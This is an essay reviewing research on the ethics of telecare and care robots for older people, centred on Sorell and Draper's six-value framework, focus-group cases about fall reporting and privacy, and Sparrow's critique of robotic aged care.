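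The evidence on video is mixed. *Effectiveness of Technology Interventions in Addressing Social Isolation, Connectedness, and Loneliness*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that virtual visits by clinicians can reduce isolation and loneliness compared with no contact. Another review it covers, of 14 studies, found no conclusive evidence that videoconferencing made older people more socially connected. Regular, frequent contact seemed to work better than contact on demand. The comparison with no contact is a serious limitation because the isolation argument concerns people who used to have a carer in the room, and video could be much better than nothing but still a poor substitute for that carer.

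Ordinary phone calls may help too. *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being* (Fothergill, Latham and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a service in which users press an "OK" button once a day and staff ring anyone who does not. Thirty people took part for eight weeks, 13 with the service and 17 on a waiting list. Calls averaged about two and a half minutes, and the optional courtesy calls for people who wanted more contact averaged over four and a half.

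Two participants who had been lonely chose the courtesy calls, and said the human contact meant more to them than the reassurance about safety. One said "you don't feel as lonely" and expected to miss the calls. Yet average loneliness scores on a standard questionnaire rose slightly, by two points, in both groups, with and without the service. The researchers suspect answering the questions may have made participants more aware of being lonely. There were too few people to show whether the service works, and two of the 13 users could easily have benefited without the average improving. Another participant, who also felt isolated, deliberately left the button unpressed every day so that someone would ring.

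## How the argument carried over to care robots

Two years after their article on telecare, Sorell and Draper applied much of the same thinking to carebots, robots that help to care for people. The 2014 paper repeats their reply to the surveillance charge only in a note and gives more space to isolation. In 2012 they had discussed isolation as a harm that technology might cause. They now also saw it as a problem that a robot might help to solve, along with physical decline.

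The robot was the Care-O-bot, which the ACCOMPANY project adapted for people who live alone and can make their own decisions but are becoming frail. It moves around the home, has an arm, and carries a tray with a touch screen. It can fetch a drink, remind its user of a doctor's appointment, connect her to video calls and detect a fall. It also learns her routine, so if she usually wakes at nine it can have a drink ready then. It can give her wishes priority over a visitor's orders.

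The robot was not completely obedient, and the simple face on its screen could show "displeasure" when the user was impatient. Roboticists in Siena gave it this face in the hope that people who dealt mainly with a machine would keep up their social skills. Sorell and Draper thought this might benefit even users who did not much like it, a view in slight tension with the priority they give to users' choices.

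### Presence and its price

Sorell and Draper say a thing has "presence" if being with it stops a person feeling alone. A cuddly toy probably has presence for a child, even when years of handling have worn it to a lump of cloth, while a familiar bed probably doesn't and a mop in the same room doesn't. They credit the Care-O-bot with "sophisticated presence" because it follows its user around, seems to take an interest in what she is doing, and responds to her.

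Their evidence comes from older people who spent short periods with the robot in an experimental smart home. Some could imagine becoming attached to it, but this falls well short of showing that it would still comfort them after a year of evenings alone.

Presence also relieves loneliness more than isolation. A woman may feel less alone with a robot and still see nobody, and a council that believes she has company may find it easier to cancel her carer's visits. Sorell and Draper accept that a robot makes up for very little of the human contact a person lacks. They think a robot companion needs presence, but that presence is far from enough to make a robot a carer.

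Sorell and Draper also doubted that the Care-O-bot was worth its price. Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to petting, also has presence and is much cheaper. If loneliness were the main problem, simple robots and regular video calls might be enough. The Care-O-bot combines company, monitoring and physical help in one machine, but they were not sure how much that advantage matters. They wrote that, once cost is considered, there may be nothing to recommend such a robot over simpler equipment.

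Much of the ethical framework for the care robot is about who makes decisions and who receives information. Those questions arise just as much with a fall sensor, so the framework can be worth writing even if one would hesitate to buy the robot.

### Six values, with autonomy first

Sorell and Draper argue that the design of a robot companion should promote six values. Two of them, autonomy (choosing for oneself) and independence (not having to rely on others to act on one's choices), also figure in their discussion of telecare. The other four are:

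- **Enablement:** having, or being able to get, the means to act on one's goals and choices.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain and harm without difficulty.
- **Privacy:** pursuing one's goals and acting on one's choices unobserved.
- **Social connectedness:** regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe ways to meet strangers of one's choosing.

Autonomy should normally prevail when the six values conflict, for the same reason that Sorell and Draper prefer telecare the resident controls. Younger people can be forgetful or unsteady on their feet without losing the right to make their own decisions, so frailty alone doesn't justify taking that right away from older people.

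Suppose a robot keeps prompting a woman to use her walker. She would rather move about freely and be bruised for a week than use the walker or stay in her chair. Sorell and Draper would let her, and would build the robot so that she could switch the prompts off. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want a high threshold for interference, because very cautious safety rules could leave a frail person with almost no autonomy. Sorell made a similar point in a Robohub article about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. He wrote that allowing people to injure themselves is sometimes a way of respecting their autonomy.

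The example makes her choice look easier than it is. She can only choose to risk a fall, and that fall might break her hip rather than bruise her. Still, 45-year-olds who ride motorcycles also choose risks whose outcomes they can't control, and we generally let them.

A user's autonomy does not always take priority. Sorell and Draper discuss a case from Sharkey and Sharkey, who also write on robot ethics, in which a user orders a lifting robot to drop him over a high balcony. The robot should refuse even though the request might be competent, because it would not normally be able to tell whether it was.

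### Whether the robot may report a fall

Sorell and Draper value privacy partly because it helps people be autonomous. Someone who can try things unobserved can find out what she can still do and plan accordingly. A carebot should therefore not normally report on its user to outsiders, or let anyone in, without her permission. If her bath overflows, the robot can turn off the water and ask her what to do next. It should ask her son instead only if she is incapacitated.

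Yet they also write that a carebot may sometimes have to report a fall to a carer or a monitoring hub against the user's wishes. The word "normally" makes the two positions formally consistent, but a designer still can't tell from it which falls the robot should report.

If the woman is unconscious, the robot should call for help, since she cannot exercise her autonomy until she recovers. If she has a bruise and wants to be left alone, it should tell nobody. The case is harder if she may have broken her hip and tells the robot not to call anyone. Sorell and Draper let safety outweigh autonomy when there is a threat of serious harm, so the robot should presumably call. But a 45-year-old with a broken hip can refuse an ambulance, and the framework is supposed to give older people the same discretion.

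The balcony case helps only partly, because there the robot would cause the harm itself, whereas here it would only be keeping quiet about the fall. But in both cases the robot has too little information. After a fall, it may not be able to tell a broken hip from a bruised one, or a considered refusal from confusion after a blow to the head. That is a good reason to put her in touch with a person who can ask her, but a weaker reason to send someone into her house if she clearly refuses. Sorell and Draper do not draw this distinction, though it would make their two positions fit together better. Putting her in touch with someone would still take away some of her privacy, because that person would know she had fallen.

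### The interests of carers

Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their framework treats carers as possible threats to an older person's autonomy and ignores the carers' hard work and sacrifices. For example, a woman who refuses her walker and breaks her hip may need her daughter's help for months. On this view, the more someone depends on others, the less freedom she should have to take risks, and the more the robot should tell her carers.

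Sorell and Draper reply that autonomous older people do not necessarily overburden their carers. They also limit the question to designing carebots for people with moderate physical disabilities and almost no cognitive impairment. They think the conflict between autonomy and high dependence does not arise for this group. Carers may have a right to know some things and even to veto some decisions, but they generally have to justify it.

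The reply is reasonable for someone who is only slightly frail. But people usually become frailer, and a single fall can make a moderately disabled person highly dependent. A robot that stays in the home for years will need rules for what to do as its user becomes more dependent.

### What 21 focus groups thought about Louis

Sorell and Draper next asked whether the people most affected would agree with them. In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) analysed discussions from 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 123 participants were 55 older people (aged 62 to 95), 30 informal carers (such as relatives) and 38 paid carers.

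Each group discussed four invented cases. In one, Marie will not walk enough to help her leg ulcers heal, and she misleads her nurse about it. In another, Frank's daughter wants his robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum. In a third, Nina's robot refuses to help her when she is rude.

The fourth case is Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns looking after him while he was in bed. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, and he refuses because he doesn't want them rushing round every time. They also want to block the website where he loses money at poker.

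The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should summon help after a fall even if Louis didn't want it to. But most participants did not want it to report every fall. They would give him time to get up (one paid carer suggested ten minutes) and let him choose whom to notify. He could adjust the delay within narrow limits but could not switch the alert off.

Participants tended to put autonomy first unless there was a serious risk to safety. The older people generally thought that Louis's wishes should prevail if nobody could find a compromise. Paid carers were less willing to give way, and one would have told him that the alert was "the bare minimum" for supporting him at home.

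Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed. Their framework already allowed the robot to report some falls against the user's wishes, so they and the focus groups disagree mainly about who sets the threshold for reporting. In 2014 they had suggested that competent people might decide for themselves what counts as an emergency. The focus groups would give Louis some say in this, but not the final decision.

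Participants were more comfortable with the robot sending health information to professionals than to relatives. One older Dutch participant saw no reason to tell the daughters-in-law about Louis's blood pressure when his doctor already knew. Several people mentioned Big Brother, including paid carers who feared that the robot would monitor them. Draper, Sorell and colleagues acknowledged in a 2014 conference paper on the same groups, *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, that the 2012 argument about surveillance "only goes some way" to allaying such fears. This concession brings them closer to Chiapperino and colleagues.

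Draper and Sorell would let the older person control access to the data. They argue that Marie's nurse should not use the robot's records to check whether she is telling the truth without her consent, since patients without robots can mislead their nurses too. They add that a robot may intrude less than a human carer because it is not nosy and does not judge. This is somewhat reassuring, provided nosy people can't read the robot's records.

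The study has serious limits. Draper and Sorell wrote the cases to bring out conflicts between their six values, and they accept that this almost certainly biased the results, so the study is weak evidence that the list is complete. Participants were also judging an imagined robot, and many came from the project's existing user panels. The finding about falls deserves more weight because it went against Draper and Sorell's own emphasis on autonomy, although the story, in which Louis has just been ill from lying on the floor, was likely to push people towards safety.

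### Agreeing the rules in advance

Some participants assumed that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Draper and Sorell include such an agreement in their own proposal. They say that whoever supplies the robot should discuss it with the older person individually, offer a trial period, and agree with her who will receive which data. She should normally be able to veto sharing with particular people. She might also be able to pause the monitoring for short periods, though Draper and Sorell worry that an abusive carer could force her to pause it.

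An agreement would help with the problem of falls. If Louis agrees in January that the robot will call someone after he has spent ten minutes on the floor, it is following his decision when it calls in June, even if he objects at the time. But adults can usually change their minds, and the worse his alternatives are, the less freely he agrees. One informal carer imagined people signing for a robot "instead of going into a care home". Someone who signs on those terms is in much the same position as a telecare user who would lose her home if she switched off the sensors.

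Jenkins and Draper (2015) used the same focus groups for *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, and were more sympathetic to carers than the 2014 paper was. They argue that carers' interests can sometimes take precedence, for example when relatives might have to deal with debts from online gambling. They also suggest that limiting someone's autonomy in the short term may protect it later, as when a prompt call after a fall prevents an illness that would leave the person more dependent.

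Jenkins and Draper were surprised that the older people's groups were the most open to monitoring by the robot, even though older people were the ones who stood to lose privacy. They think a robot could also help protect people from neglect or abuse by carers. But they warn that relatives who feel the robot has displaced them may withdraw, leaving the older person with less company and less care.

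Monitoring can also make the robot a worse companion, because a user may not trust a robot that reports to her nurse. Jenkins and Draper would put safety before companionship, partly because reviews had found only weak evidence that companion robots work. They admit that this leaves it unclear what a robot offers beyond ordinary telecare.

### Sparrow's robotic nursing home

In *Robots in aged care*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) imagines a nursing home with no human staff. Robots wash, feed and entertain the residents, a call centre in India provides medical care, and relatives visit by video. Nobody from outside has set foot in the building for five years. Sparrow argues that this would be a dystopia even though the residents seem happy.

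Sparrow argues that a good life requires recognition and respect as well as happiness. People give you recognition when they acknowledge you as a particular person and a valued member of the community, and respect when they give your aims equal weight with their own. Both are relationships between human beings, so a robot can provide neither, however convincing it is. Presence is much easier to provide because it depends only on how the user feels, and even a cuddly toy can have it. Sparrow could therefore accept everything Sorell and Draper say about the Care-O-bot's presence and still deny that the robot gives an isolated person what she lacks.

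Sparrow cites Sorell and Draper for the view that simpler devices will usually be cheaper and more effective, and he shares their worry that technology will replace human contact. He thinks it naive to expect care providers under financial pressure to spend the savings from robots on more time with people. His prediction is plausible, but the evidence on telecare is mixed. Some English councils did replace carers with equipment, while the Whole System Demonstrator trial found no fall in the number of weeks of home care.

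Sparrow disagrees with Sorell and Draper about how much an older person's choice can justify. He grants that autonomy is the most plausible argument for care robots, but thinks it is weaker than it looks, because a person who freely chooses a robot still loses recognition and may be worse off. Sorell and Draper could accept this and reply that the choice is hers to make, as it is when she refuses to use her walker.

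Sparrow's point about options is harder to answer. If governments invest in robots instead of carers' wages, older people may have to choose between a robot and no help at all. They will probably choose the robot and may become content with it. The six values are little help because they guide the design of a robot that someone has already decided to offer. Sorell and Draper's 2012 argument is more useful. They hold that if a state saves money through technology, it is responsible for any isolation that results.

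Sparrow also objects that engineers, officials and companies have far more influence over robot design than isolated older people do. Sorell and Draper want designers to consult older people, and ACCOMPANY did. Its panels cared about mobility, looking after themselves and isolation, but not much about "co-learning", in which the robot and its user adapt to each other. Sorell and Draper still thought the project could keep co-learning because users might benefit from it. They may be right about the benefit, but the decision illustrates Sparrow's point about who decides.

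### Later work on the framework

In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) examined five principles of robotics that came out of a retreat sponsored by British research councils. They found three of the principles difficult to interpret and tried to resolve some conflicts between them. Some of the difficulties arise because designers may intend a care robot to promote its user's autonomy. For instance, a safety requirement is fairly simple to apply to a factory arm, but harder to apply to a robot whose user would rather risk a fall than be nagged.

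Recent reviews suggest that the framework covers only some of the issues. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) examined 248 publications and identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects, many of which could count for or against robots. For example, a robot may collect sensitive health data but spare someone the embarrassment of being helped by a human carer. It may also replace human company or provide company to someone who had none. The review describes arguments without weighing them, so it cannot show whether autonomy should come first.

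Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, criticise frameworks that start from a fixed list of values, including Sorell and Draper's. They interviewed residents, staff, relatives and others at a nursing home about a robot that would take residents to therapy sessions, and also held two focus groups. Their 23 participants raised calmness and collaboration, neither of which is among Sorell and Draper's six values. Calmness was one of 14 values on cards that the researchers showed them, so the study also relied partly on a fixed list. Collaboration was not on the cards, so it is better evidence that open questions can reveal something new. Collaboration also plausibly matters more in a nursing home, where a robot has to fit in with staff and other residents, than in the home of someone who lives alone.

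Zhong and Schmiedel also describe a study by Kim and colleagues, similar to the case of Louis, about a robot that would use a camera to detect falls in an older person's bathroom. When the person asked it to stop filming, medical staff gave more weight to dignity and autonomy, while caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty. The researchers responded by developing software that analyses the movement of a person's joints without storing the camera footage. This prevents others from seeing the footage, but somebody still has to decide whether the robot may report a fall.
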